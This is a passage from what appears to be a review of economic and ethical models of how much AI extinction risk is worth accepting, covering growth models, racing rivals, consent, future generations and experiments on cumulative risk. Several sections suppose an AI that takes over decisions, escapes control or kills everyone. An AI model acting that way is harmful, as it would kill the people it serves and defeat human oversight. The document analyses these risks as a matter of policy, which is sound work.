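Without longer lives, the patient planner has more to lose and gains little that ordinary growth wouldn't eventually provide. She accepts far more risk if the death rate halves from 1%, because her effective discount rate then falls from 0.55% to 0.05%. This raises the value of an endless stream of equally good years from about 180 years to 2,000. Since the future she could gain is eleven times as valuable, she accepts risks of around 91%.

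This extreme figure relies on the population growing faster forever. Jones also considers a case where the same number of people are born each year, everyone lives for the same fixed span, and the planner doesn't discount at all. Doubling the lifespan then doubles the number of people alive, which justifies a risk of up to 50%. A 10% risk is justified if the lifespan rises from 100 years to 111. In this kind of model, concern for future generations therefore doesn't settle whether to take the risk, because those generations would live longer too.

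The discount rate may itself include a forecast of catastrophe. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) builds on the mathematical result that mortality alone can make a person discount the future at a constant rate, as can the risk of extinction. A planner who expects other dangers to end humanity puts less weight on the years that would be lost if AI did so first. A 1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes, unaffected by AI, would raise Jones's limit for infinite consumption at a γ of 2 from 7.1% to 8.6%. With the death rate halved, the same risk would lower the limit from 30% to 24%, since the planner would also put less weight on the extra years of life.

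### What a year of life is worth

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a far more cautious result. Their planner, who discounts the future at 3% a year, chooses between ordinary growth of 1.75% a year and an AI that takes over economic decisions and raises growth to 30% a year, but might kill everyone at once. She accepts a risk of about 0.001% if γ is 2, but 45% with logarithmic utility.

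Jones's planner with a γ of 2 would accept a 4.9% risk in return for much slower growth. Most of the gap between the two models comes from an assumption about how good life is today. Growiec and Prettner set the utility of a year at zero when consumption falls to a subsistence threshold. By their numbers, people now consume about 47,000 times that threshold. With a γ of 2, a year of life is then worth around 47,000 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. People who valued their lives so highly would give up almost anything for a tiny gain in safety, and studies of what people actually pay for safety don't show this. With Jones's value and everything else unchanged, the limit in the Growiec and Prettner model would be about 8%, which is thousands of times higher than their original limit but still below 10%.

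Jones's estimate that a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption is an American average, and the value varies with how much a society consumes. With a γ of 2, a society that consumes half as much as the United States would value a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption, and one that consumes twice as much would value it at 13. Under the rule in his first model, the poorer society would start using a technology expected to bring 10% growth if the yearly extinction risk were below 4%, while the richer one would wait until it was below 0.8%. Since extinction would kill people in both, either society's decision to go ahead would expose the other to the risk, even if the other preferred to wait.

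Growiec and Prettner also consider an AI that is certain to cause extinction on some future date but makes people much richer until then. The planner with a γ of 2 accepts this only if extinction is at least 379 years away, while the one with logarithmic utility accepts it if extinction is at least 42 years away. If the danger keeps increasing as people get richer, and nobody acts to reduce it, the planner with a γ of 2 gives up the technology altogether.

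A planner who accepts a high risk may still be willing to give up a great deal to remove it. With logarithmic utility, the planner in Growiec and Prettner's model would accept the technology with a 45% chance of extinction rather than go without it. Yet she would also give up 87.5% of all consumption, every year forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. These preferences are consistent because an economy that grows by 30% a year makes up the lost consumption in about seven years. Jones (2025) examines spending on safety separately in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*

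### Growth without AI, and time to make it safer

The planner in Jones's first model has to choose between AI and an economy that doesn't grow. Tom Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, lets consumption grow by 2% a year whenever AI is off, and spreads the risk over the years in which AI runs. With nearly logarithmic utility, growth of 10% a year from AI and a yearly risk of 1%, the best length of time to run AI falls from 37 years to 15, and the total risk from 31% to 14%.

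Allowing for ordinary growth of 2% a year affects the choice in two ways. AI that brings 10% growth adds only eight percentage points, and extinction would also destroy the growth that people could have had without AI. The second effect matters most to a patient planner, who would never start using AI if her discount rate were 1% or less and utility were logarithmic. Ordinary growth makes little difference when AI brings growth of 30% a year, because 2% is small by comparison.

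In one exercise, Houlden also considered a six-month pause that reduces the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%, after which AI brings growth of 30%. He found that the pause raised welfare, by up to 3.3%, only when γ was low and either the discount rate was low or the pause cut the risk by the larger amount. He reported losses in the other cases. However, his stated assumptions seem to give a gain of about 0.2% for more cautious planners, with a γ of 2, a 2% discount rate and the larger cut in risk.

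When he let the planner choose the length of the pause, the best choices included pauses of 5 and 13 years, which would reduce the yearly risk to about 0.6% and 0.27% respectively. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code for this exercise and said that, with the error corrected, pausing is worthwhile in more cases. The original results therefore understate the case for pausing in his model.

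A pause makes AI safer only if people use the time well, as Houlden acknowledges. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models how they might use it. In the model, an AI company divides its computing power among customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. A regulator wants to keep the monthly risk of an irreversible loss of control at around 1%, without letting development fall more than a year behind schedule.

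In one plan in the paper, the company first puts all its computing power into safety, then develops AI along its original path. Its computing power doubles every six months, so if it starts a year late, it can follow that path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. It then uses whatever it can spare for more safety research. If safety research is just productive enough for this plan to meet both of the regulator's conditions, the total risk is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. The 75% is an illustrative figure that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under this plan, customers lose 13% of the value of the AI services they would have received over five years.

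The results of this scenario depend on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which Gan stresses nobody has measured. If the research is only half as productive as the scenario assumes, no plan can keep the risk that low and also meet the deadline. Gan doesn't convert the lost services and the reduced risk into a single measure of welfare. If loss of control meant extinction, Jones's table suggests that a planner with a γ of 2 or 3 would still refuse the remaining 8% risk unless AI also brought longer lives.

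Wealth can also pay for safety. Growiec and Prettner describe work by the economists Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell in which the danger rises with consumption but falls with spending on protection. As people get richer, they come to value another year of life more than further consumption, so they spend more on protection. The danger first rises and later falls, and humanity may survive. Jones's first planner also comes to value life more relative to consumption as her society gets richer, but she can reduce the danger only by switching AI off.

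### Protection from other dangers, and rivals who launch first

AI might also prevent extinction from other causes. If it removed a 1% yearly extinction risk entirely, Jones's limit for infinite consumption at a γ of 2 would rise to 39%, even without longer lives. In 2021 Damon Binder built a model around this benefit alone. Humanity faces a constant yearly extinction risk b until it launches a superintelligent system. If the system pursues the goals its makers intended, the danger ends for good, and if it doesn't, everyone dies. Waiting lowers the risk of a bad launch at a yearly rate r. To give humanity the best chance of surviving, people should launch once the risk of a bad launch has fallen to

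b/(b + r).

Bostrom's limit for an infinitely valuable prize has the same form, with a person's own death rate and impatience in place of humanity's extinction risk. If the launch risk falls by 10% a year and other dangers carry a 0.1% yearly extinction risk, people should launch when the launch risk reaches about 1%. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. To justify launching at a 10% risk, the other dangers would have to carry a yearly extinction risk of about 1.1%, roughly a thousand times the stricter upper limit that the fossil record suggests for natural causes. Anyone who accepts a 10% risk from AI for this reason must believe that nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or some other human invention is extremely likely to end humanity within a few centuries.

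Individual actors have reason to launch much sooner. Under the same formula, a government that sees a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction, perhaps in a nuclear war, should accept a launch risk of up to 9%. Binder points out that a new safety technique could then make everyone less safe. If launching carries a 12% risk, the government holds back. If researchers then publish a technique that reduces the risk to 5%, the government launches immediately, although humanity's chances would have been better if it had waited for the risk to fall to 1%.

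Competition adds to this problem. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares two rivals racing to deploy advanced AI with a planner who decides for both. The planner counts both rivals' losses from a catastrophe, while each rival counts only its own. The paper also finds that the rival most worried about the other's weak safety measures has the strongest incentive to race, even if its own safety research is unfinished. A developer might therefore agree with a planner that a 10% risk of catastrophe is far too high and still launch at that risk, because it expects its rival to launch at 20%.

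## Ethical arguments about a risk that everyone shares

Jones's planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of one person in ten, because each person's own risk is 10% either way. Jones notes that a planner who distinguished the two might accept less extinction risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* relies on the same equivalence in a footnote suggesting that the probability of doom could also stand for the share of humanity expected to die at the launch.

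In Jones's model, a 10% risk of extinction and the certain death of a tenth of humanity also cause the same expected loss to later generations. Population grows at a fixed rate in the model, so if a tenth of humanity died today, every later generation would be a tenth smaller. In reality, the population might recover from such a loss, but not from extinction. If population eventually levels off at a size that depends on resources and on how many children people want, the survivors' descendants would still reach that size, only later.

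### Killing 97% so that 3% can live longer

One reader of Bostrom's paper objected with a thought experiment. Suppose someone could give 3% of humanity 1,400 years of life by killing the other 97% today. Bostrom's simplest model treats this plan as equal to a launch with a 97% risk of extinction, yet almost everyone would find the plan monstrous. For anyone who cares even slightly about what happens after her own death, the launch is even worse, because it would probably leave nobody alive, while the plan is certain to leave 240 million people who could rebuild. Anyone who rejects the plan should therefore reject the launch.

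The reader adjusted the plan to remove other differences. A lottery could choose the victims, so everyone faces the same chance. It could draw whole groups of friends and relatives, so few survivors grieve. The survivors could receive every other benefit of a successful launch.

The argument also applies at lower risks. In Bostrom's timing model, someone who faces a 10% risk that falls by a tenth each year should launch immediately. The matching plan would kill 800 million people to benefit the other 7.2 billion.

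Bostrom replied that killing a random part of humanity may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the outcomes are the same. Many moral theories treat intended deaths as worse than deaths that are only risked. But the plan can be changed to work without deliberate killing. Suppose a cure for ageing works only if someone releases it into the air, and it will kill one person in ten. Nobody wants those deaths or knows who will die. Many people would probably still refuse to release it, so the objection doesn't depend only on the killing being deliberate.

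He also pointed out that a lottery gives people equal chances but extremely unequal results, which troubles some egalitarians. Extinction is better in this respect because everyone dies. But someone who prefers a 10% risk of extinction for this reason must think that avoiding the inequality is worth risking the existence of every later generation.

### Deaths together and deaths apart

In 1984 Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff asked how much weight one accident that kills N people should have, compared with N accidents that each kill one. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, define the possible answers by comparing risks with the same expected number of deaths. A risk is more catastrophic if its possible death tolls are spread more widely around that average. People who prefer the narrower spread are catastrophe averse, those who prefer the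 wider one are catastrophe accepting, and those who are indifferent are catastrophe neutral. Ralph Keeney had worked with the same idea in 1980, but only for gambles in which one possible outcome was no deaths.

Their example is the American president and vice-president, who don't fly together. If every flight had a 10% chance of crashing, the possibilities would be:

| | Neither dies | One dies | Both die |
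|---|---|---|---|
| Same plane | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Separate planes | 81% | 18% | 1% |

The expected number of deaths is 0.2 in both rows. Separate planes make it more likely that someone dies, but the country almost always keeps at least one of its two leaders. This is an argument for giving extra weight to deaths that happen together, and it is far stronger for humanity as a whole, because nobody would be left to take over.

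The legal scholar Cass Sunstein also favours giving catastrophes more weight than their expected death toll implies. He compares a one-in-a-million chance that 200 million people will die with the certain death of 200. The expected toll is the same, but he thinks that losing 200 million people, about two-thirds of the American population, would be much more than a million times as bad as losing 200, because of what it would do to the society that remained. He worries that governments would give the larger danger the lowest priority, since people tend to neglect remote risks.

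The economist Thomas Schelling gave a reason to prefer a risk in which everyone lives or dies together. In 1968 he imagined a family of four who have to fly and can choose among four planes, one of which has a hidden defect. Each person has a one-in-four chance of dying however they split up. If they take separate planes, one of them is certain to die and the other three will mourn. If they fly together, they will probably all live, and if they die, hardly any of the family will be left to grieve. Schelling thought society should encourage them to take the same plane.

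Extinction would leave no one to grieve, so in this one respect it would be less bad than the death of 800 million people. But the family in Schelling's argument is a tiny part of a society that continues without them. His argument is about grief within the family and leaves out nearly everything that people would lose if no society survived.

There is also a simple case for neutrality, which means counting every death equally. A government that counts each death in a large disaster twice will pay to prevent one such death even when the same money could prevent almost two deaths in small accidents, so more people will die in total. Accident victims have as much to lose as disaster victims, and the policy is hard to justify to them when the disaster would leave society working normally.

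Rheinberger and Treich note that sharing a risk more fairly can make a catastrophe more likely. Suppose two people must bear a total 20% risk of death. If one of them bears all of it, they can't both die. If each bears an independent 10% risk, there is a 1% chance that they both die. A society therefore can't always share risk fairly and also keep the chance of the worst result small.

Experiments give little support to the idea that people are generally catastrophe averse. Of the 19 results that Rheinberger and Treich list, 13 point to acceptance, three to aversion, and three are mixed. People's choices also depend heavily on wording. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told people that a disease was expected to kill 600. Offered a choice between 400 certain deaths and a gamble with a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths and a one-third chance of none, 78% took the gamble. When the same options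 were described by how many people would be saved, 72% chose the certain result. Most of the studies involved fewer than 1,000 lives, all were hypothetical, and few participants had ever thought like a planner, so the results don't show that people would gamble with everyone's lives.

### Consent and the right to opt out

The heart patient in Bostrom's comparison can refuse the operation. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, asks whether anything similar is possible when the patient is humanity. He imagines riding in a taxi with two members of his family when a bridge ahead starts to lift. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap, and any sane passenger would say no, because it would save only five minutes at a 1% risk of killing all four people in the car.

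Häggström compares the taxi driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which was about to release GPT-5 when Häggström was writing. He sees even stronger reasons for restraint in Altman's case, because nobody had a reliable estimate of the risk, far more people could die, and Altman had asked few or none of them, whereas the driver did at least ask.

If the people in the taxi have 40 years left to live on average, a 1% risk of dying in the bridge jump shortens each person's expected life by about 146 days, roughly 40,000 times the five minutes they would save. Someone who thinks superintelligence would bring centuries of life won't find this a fair comparison. It better fits the release of a single product such as GPT-5, which was never likely to cure ageing. But even a driver with an excellent reason to jump the bridge should ask his passengers first.

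Doctors seek informed consent, which each patient can withhold. Häggström draws on the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson to explain why this standard is hard to apply to large projects. If everyone affected has a veto, almost nothing large can go ahead. Even if only one person in a million objected to launching superintelligence, there would be 8,000 vetoes. If a project can proceed despite objections, Hansson thinks the term "informed consent" no longer fits, because the procedure "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

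Häggström accepts that giving everyone a veto would have halted the technological progress that made societies rich. He asks instead for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. In 2025 he wrote that neither condition held. In his 2026 criticism of Bostrom, he wrote that consent would require at least "a solid majority of the world's population".

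Approval by a majority doesn't mean that everyone has consented. If 60% of humanity voted to accept the risk, 3.2 billion people would face it despite having voted against it or being too young to vote. Adult voters would also tend to favour an early launch, because in Bostrom's model older people gain most from one, and the children who would lose most if it failed can't vote.

A vote can be a fair way to settle a question on which someone has to lose. Refusing the gamble, like taking it, affects people who haven't agreed to it. A woman with a fatal illness who would gladly take the 10% risk can't opt out of a delay, just as a child can't opt out of a launch. A universal veto would protect the child but not the woman, because continuing the present course would need nobody's permission.

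Hansson holds that everyone has a prima facie right not to be put at risk by others, a right that good enough reasons can override. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, doesn't rely on rights, but he agrees that whoever imposes a risk has to justify it to each person exposed. He thinks larger benefits to others are not enough to justify imposing a risk of extreme suffering on people who haven't agreed to it. It also matters who decides, who stands to gain, and what kind of gain it is.

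To explain the last point, Knutsson describes a driver rushing an injured stranger to hospital. The driver may put pedestrians at slightly greater risk if it saves the stranger from chronic pain, but it would be wrong to expose them to the same danger just to make someone's pleasure more intense. He calls the more intense pleasure a pure benefit, meaning one that doesn't reduce anything bad.

By this standard, a cure for ageing is a serious reason to impose a risk, since it would prevent illness and death. Satisfying humanity's curiosity, as in Aaronson's bargain, and making rich people richer are much closer to pure benefits. Jones's planner also accepts more risk for longer lives than for wealth, but does so because extra consumption quickly loses value as people get richer. Knutsson's distinction would apply even if extra consumption kept its value.

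Unlike a man who risks a stranger's life to make his own fortune, the head of an AI company would die in the catastrophe too. But his interests still differ from other people's. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* mentions glory, profit and influence as reasons someone might want superintelligence sooner, and only a few people stand to gain much of these.

### Everyday risks to other people

People put others in danger all the time without asking. In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blogger Nicholas Decker uses this against anyone who opposes advanced AI on moral principle. A commuter may run someone over, and a conversation may pass on the flu. Even playing outside could, in theory, start an epidemic that ends humanity. Decker concludes that imposing a risk of death can't be wrong in itself, and that anyone who argues about the size of the risk has already accepted consequentialism,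 the view that only outcomes matter.

Häggström agrees that the acceptable risk can't be zero, because even crossing a street might set off events that end in a global catastrophe, much as a driver's wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war. He wouldn't object to a model with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of ending civilisation. He hesitates at one in a million, because the expected toll is 8,000 deaths, which is a great many for one product. He takes that figure seriously but doesn't treat it as decisive, since philosophers still disagree about how to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses. He doesn't specify his own limit but says it is far below the current risk, which he estimates as a double-digit percentage. He wants developers to prove that a system is safe before they release it.

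A person can care about the size of a risk without being a consequentialist, contrary to what Decker says. Someone who believes in a right that can be overridden by strong enough reasons may still need to know how large the danger is. The law lets a sober driver expose pedestrians to a small risk but punishes a drunk driver for exposing them to a larger one, even if he hits nobody.

If other people's driving gave each of us a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying every year, the total risk would take more than 1,000 years to reach 10%. Most people who face this danger also use the roads themselves, so they impose roughly similar risks on each other. After a crash, courts can punish a careless driver, insurers can compensate the victim's family, and engineers can redesign the junction. None of this would be possible after extinction. The comparison shows that people may impose some risk on each other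 without asking, but it gives little support for imposing a risk as large as 10%.

Decker also believes that everyone alive would accept an offer of immortality that carried some risk of death. Polls can test part of this claim. But predicting that people would agree doesn't entitle anyone to act as if they had, particularly when there is time to ask them.

### Accepting the same risk again

A risk limit that sounds moderate for one decision can be reckless if it is applied repeatedly. Häggström warns against applying a personal limit to each new AI model. If a 2% risk is acceptable for GPT-5, it would seem acceptable for GPT-6, GPT-7 and every rival's model too. The last column of the table shows the highest risk a person could accept each time while keeping the total at 10%.

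| Times accepted | Total risk at 2% each | Total risk at 10% each | Limit each time for a 10% total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 10% | 41% | 2.1% |
| 7 | 13% | 52% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 33% | 88% | 0.53% |
| 35 | 51% | 97% | 0.30% |

A 10% risk taken seven times, or a 2% risk taken 35 times, is more likely than not to end in catastrophe. The same arithmetic applies when different people take the risks. If five companies each launch a system with a 2% risk, humanity faces a risk of almost 10%, although no company accepted more than 2%.

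These totals don't require the risks to be independent. Each risk only has to be 2% or 10% given everything people know at the time, including that they survived the earlier ones. But surviving one gamble can lower the estimated risk of the next. In the earlier example, the 10% is a weighted average of a 48% risk if AI is hard to control (a one-in-five chance) and a 0.5% risk if it isn't. If humanity survives the first gamble, AI is probably easier to control than people feared, and the next gamble carries a risk of only 6%. Seven gambles of this kind have a total risk of 23% instead of 52%. People lose this advantage if they respond by building more dangerous systems until the risk is back at 10%.

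Someone who maximises expected utility might accept even the higher total risk. With a 10% threshold, she needs each success to make the world 11% better. Seven successes would make it 2.1 times as good, just enough to make up for a 52% chance of losing everything. After 35 successes it would be 40 times as good, but humanity would have less than a 3% chance of getting there. She can't keep accepting these gambles indefinitely if there is a limit to how good life can become. If the world could never be more than twice as good as it is now, she should accept a total risk of at most 50%, however many gambles it is divided into.

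A threshold is also the most risk someone would accept for a particular benefit, which people can gain only once. Aaronson would accept a risk of up to 2% in return for the answers to all of humanity's greatest questions. A model that supplies a few of those answers justifies only part of the 2%, and once people have all the answers, the same reason can't justify any further risk.

Humanity can accept repeated risks of extinction without making extinction inevitable. If people accept a 5% risk now and half as much each time after that, the total risk stays just below 10%, no matter how often they repeat it. Some people conclude that humanity must refuse every such risk from now on, because anyone willing to take one will take others until the species dies out, but this doesn't follow. People need a limit on the total risk and some way to make each company count the others' risks toward it.

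The problem is smaller if a superintelligence would reliably protect humanity, because further gambles would then be unnecessary. The 10% would cover a single launch, but it would still have to include the risks from every weaker system that people release before it.

### People not yet born

In 1984 the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Most people see a bigger difference between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because the survivors of a 99% loss could have descendants for a very long time.

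Häggström illustrates the scale with a conservative estimate from Bostrom's earlier work that 10¹⁶ people might yet live on Earth, 1.25 million times the present population. If those lives count fully, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction means an expected loss of 10 billion lives, compared with 8,000 if only people alive today count.

Counting future generations can sharply reduce the acceptable risk. Bostrom's break-even risk of 97% is based only on people alive today. If success does nothing for later generations, and each of the 10¹⁶ future lives counts as much as the remaining life of someone alive now, the break-even risk falls to about 1 in 37,000. Giving each future life 1/4,000 of that weight is enough to lower the break-even risk to 10%.

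The limit rises again if AI would also lengthen the lives of later generations, as in Jones's model. Delaying AI to make it safer then matters more than refusing it. If humanity could last another million years, a ten-year delay would sacrifice at most a hundred-thousandth of that future, so it would be worthwhile if it reduced extinction risk by just 0.001 percentage points.

Häggström sees merit in this reasoning about future lives but now considers it unnecessary, because the prospect of AI killing everyone alive by 2030 is reason enough to act. He also distrusts its more extreme versions. Bostrom's largest estimates include people who settle other galaxies or live as software, and on some of those numbers even a 10⁻³⁰ risk of extinction means an expected loss of trillions of lives. Taken literally, this would rule out even ordinary acts such as crossing a street. The argument against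 a 10% risk doesn't depend on such tiny probabilities, though the number of future people remains a guess.

People who care about the future can consider some outcomes worse than extinction. Knutsson is more worried about futures with enormous amounts of suffering, which become possible once people can create vast numbers of new beings. He argues that we should generally try to prevent extinction only in ways that don't make such futures more likely. Someone who agrees with him needs to know how much of the 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe consists of futures worth reaching.

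Decker argues the opposite, that only the preferences of people alive now should count. In his view, extinction is just a "shuffling up of deaths" that would happen anyway. Future people also couldn't be asked whether they accept the risk, because which people will exist depends on what people do today. If a couple conceives a child a moment later, a different person is born. A world with advanced AI and a world without it would therefore soon contain entirely different people, and nobody in either could complain of having missed the other.

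In the same book, Parfit drew a different lesson from this puzzle. Suppose one generation uses up the world's resources, and people two centuries later have hard lives that are still worth living. None of them would have existed under a more careful policy, so none is worse off because of the waste. Most people think the waste was wrong anyway, which suggests that a choice can be bad without being worse for any particular person.

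People alive today would also lose a great deal by dying earlier. A 10% chance of extinction today takes away, on average, a tenth of their remaining years, or about 32 billion years in all. Decker answers that the dead experience nothing and so can't mind. But the same is true of a man who dies in a car crash at 30, and few people think the crash only changed the date of his death.

A strict focus on people alive today also leaves out many potential victims when the risk extends over decades. At the current rate of about 130 million births a year, roughly 4 billion people will be born in the next thirty years. A catastrophe at the end of that time would kill most of them along with everyone else, and many of them would be adults by then.

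## Experiments and polls on long-run risks

A constant risk of 0.35% a year adds up to a 10% risk over thirty years, but experiments since the 1970s have found that people respond more strongly to the larger number. Nearly all of these experiments concern floods, car crashes or small sums of money, so they are only indirect evidence about how people would judge a global catastrophe.

### Seat belts on one trip and over a lifetime

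In the 1970s few American motorists wore seat belts, although most knew that belts prevent injuries. In 1978 Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, put this down partly to the low risk of any single journey. They estimated that about one trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. A driver who leaves her belt off nearly always arrives unharmed and has saved herself some trouble, so each trip strengthens the habit. But the average American made about 800 car trips a year, or 40,000 over fifty years. Her chance of a fatal accident in that time was

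1 − (1 − 1/3,500,000)^40,000 ≈ 1.1%,

and the same calculation gives a 33% chance of at least one disabling injury.

The researchers recruited 79 volunteers, mostly students, to see whether the lifetime figures would change their minds. Of the 41 people who read the figures for a single trip, four (10%) thought the information would affect how often they wore a seat belt. Of those who read the lifetime figures, which covered 40,000 trips, 39% expected to wear one more often. Support for a law requiring seat belts or air bags was 54% in the single-trip group and 78% in the lifetime group.

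These differences are large, but the experiment can't show how much of them came from the numbers, because each group also read an argument. People given the single-trip figures read that seat belts were "just not necessary", while people given the lifetime figures read that they were "quite important". The sample was also small, so the 24-point difference in support for a law has a margin of error of about 20 points. The volunteers only predicted their behaviour, and Slovic and colleagues warned that any change might not last once people had made more safe trips.

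Schwalm and Slovic (1982) tested whether behaviour would change in a larger study, *Development and Test of a Motivational Approach and Materials*. They randomly assigned 285 people to eight groups. Five groups saw or heard advertisements that gave the lifetime odds of a serious injury as one in three. The others watched crash survivors praising seat belts or a film about drunk driving, or received no message.

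| Message | Share who reported wearing belts more often |
|---|---|
| Lifetime odds, on both television and radio | 31% |
| Lifetime odds, on television (two versions) | 20% and 24% |
| Lifetime odds, on radio (two versions) | 11% and 14% |
| Crash survivors, no odds | 9% |
| Drunk driving | 14% |
| None | 6% |

The television advertisements seem to have helped, but the radio versions did no better than a film that had nothing to do with seat belts. Each group had only 35 to 37 members, so one person changes a percentage by almost three points. Schwalm and Slovic also observed whether participants were wearing belts. Use rose sharply during the study, but they couldn't link the rise to any particular message and suspected that the experiment itself had caused it.

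### Rare disasters and frequent small losses

Slovic and colleagues also described an experiment in which people played farmers and decided whether to insure against five natural hazards. The rarer the hazard, the more damage it did, so the average loss was the same for all five. Insurance against any of them cost $500, slightly more than the average loss.

| Chance of the loss | Size of the loss | Share who bought insurance |
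|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $247,500 | 33% |
| 1% | $49,500 | 45% |
| 5% | $9,900 | 52% |
| 10% | $4,950 | 49% |
| 25% | $1,980 | 73% |

Players insured least against the largest loss, which would have cost them the farm. The standard economic theory of insurance predicts the opposite, because people can absorb a small loss themselves but cannot recover from ruin. Slovic and colleagues suggested that people ignore dangers whose probability seems close to zero, however bad the outcome, and that insurance looks like a poor investment to someone who doesn't expect to make a claim.

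A 10% chance of catastrophe over thirty years works out to a yearly risk between those in the first two rows of the table. Someone who thinks about it one year at a time may therefore never consider how bad the catastrophe would be. Slovic and colleagues saw some sense in ignoring small probabilities, since nobody has enough time or attention to worry about every elevator and dam. But this only makes sense when the total risk is small, and a yearly figure doesn't show whether it is.

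Some rare dangers do frighten people. Many people feared nuclear accidents in the 1970s, and Slovic and colleagues attributed this fear to news reports. The public had no direct experience of reactor safety, and journalists covered breakdowns more than normal operation. Most people also depend on news reports to judge the chance of a global catastrophe, so their concern may rise and fall with the coverage, even when the risk stays the same.

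### Flood risk over one year and over thirty

Flood maps usually give a house's flood risk as a yearly chance, such as 1%. In *The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication*, Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher (2006) reported that in two of their three studies, people given flood figures for a longer period, such as thirty years, perceived more danger than people given figures for one year. Keller and colleagues were mainly interested in how fear affects judgements of risk, and they measured how dangerous a flood seemed, not what people would pay to avoid it.

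*Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) reports experiments on whether people will pay to avoid a small, repeated risk of loss. It cites an official estimate that only 17% of the residents worst affected by Hurricane Harvey in 2017 had flood insurance. In the first experiment, held online, each participant received $95 and chose in each of fifteen rounds between paying $0.45 and taking a 1% chance of losing $45. Half the participants were told the 1% chance of a loss in each round, and the other half were told the 26% chance of at least one loss in thirty rounds. One participant in a hundred played for real money. Later experiments presented the same choice as flood insurance.

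| Experiment | Participants | Paid for protection when told "1%" | Paid for protection when told "26%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gamble | 1,076 | 58% | 70% |
| Flood insurance | 2,076 | 62% | 77% |
| Flood insurance, with money carried from round to round | 1,051 | 56% | 68% |
| Flood insurance, for people living in flood-prone areas | 1,019 | 72% | 78% |

The percentages are for the first round. The long-run figure raised the share who chose protection by 6 to 15 percentage points, so most people would probably have made the same choice with either number. These results are much better evidence than the seat-belt experiment, because the samples were large, the figures were presented without an argument, and some participants had money at stake. The effect was smallest in flood-prone areas, perhaps partly because people there were already more inclined to insure.

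Chaudhry and colleagues tested whether the effect would fade once people saw the outcome of each choice. In the plain gamble, about one person in a hundred gave up protection each round as long as no loss occurred. Over fifteen rounds, this decline slightly outweighed the initial effect of the 26% figure, although people who had seen that figure remained more likely to pay for protection. Seeing a loss stopped the decline. The first flood version showed no such decline. Among people in flood-prone areas, the two groups chose protection about equally often in the round immediately after a flood, when everyone had just been reminded of the danger.

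Safe years could reduce concern about a global catastrophe in a similar way. A homeowner who drops her flood insurance can buy it again after a neighbour's house floods, but humanity will not see another civilisation go extinct first. Smaller disasters and near misses may still serve as warnings.

The experiments don't show that people who saw "26%" chose better. In the plain gamble, protection cost exactly the average loss, so someone who cared only about her average winnings had no reason to prefer either option. The payment rules also made the thirty-round figure largely irrelevant. Only one randomly chosen round counted for payment, and in three of the four experiments the money returned to its starting level before each round. A participant without protection therefore had a 1% chance of a loss in the round that counted. Participants also responded to the thirty-round figure even though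 they knew the game would last fewer than 25 rounds.

### Working out the total without help

People who know only the yearly risk seldom estimate the total well. Chaudhry and colleagues cite a series of studies in which people underestimated how much a repeated risk adds up. Simple addition gives a slightly high answer, 30% for thirty rounds at 1% when the correct total is 26%, so people whose guesses fall far short are not adding the risks together.

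*Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)*, a study of aviation decisions about hazardous weather, cites research in which even trained workers in the American air traffic system knew that forecasts were uncertain but failed to allow for this properly in their decisions. The study recommends showing them the chance of meeting at least one hazard on the whole route, rather than expecting them to calculate it. The label "100-year flood" also obscures the cumulative risk over many years, according to *Characters matter*, which tested different ways of describing flood risk in three communities.

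Difficulty working out how yearly risks accumulate can't explain why someone accepts a risk she states as 10% over several decades, because she already has the total. It may explain why other people don't worry about the same danger when they hear it as a yearly figure.

### Alarming totals and distant dates

A longer period makes the total risk larger, but it also allows the disaster to happen further in the future. Chaudhry and colleagues separated these two effects in their last experiment. People were more likely to choose protection when the probability was larger, but its size affected their choices less when it covered a longer period. This is reasonable, because a 26% chance over 200 years means a yearly risk of about 0.15%, while the same chance over 30 years means a yearly risk of 1%.

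In an account of this research, Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, suggested that insurers might need to state the risk of very rare floods over very long periods. A yearly risk of 0.1% comes to only 1% over a decade, which might not persuade anyone, but to 18% over 200 years. By the same method, a 10% risk of catastrophe over thirty years would become 50% over 200 years. The larger figure is relevant to someone who cares about later generations, but it would mislead someone who wants to know the risk in her own lifetime, because most of the extra risk falls after everyone alive today would normally have died.

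Some people dismiss a long-run danger altogether. According to *Insights into Flood Risk Misperceptions of Homeowners in the Dutch River Delta*, 28% of respondents from Dutch areas at risk of flooding expected that a flood would never reach their current home. The study calls this a serious misperception. Some respondents may have meant only that they didn't expect a flood while they lived there, which could be a sensible forecast. If a flood comes once in 1,000 years on average, someone who stays for thirty years has a 97% chance of avoiding it. The wording also mattered, since only about 15% chose "zero" when the question offered categories of probability instead of asking how often a flood would occur.

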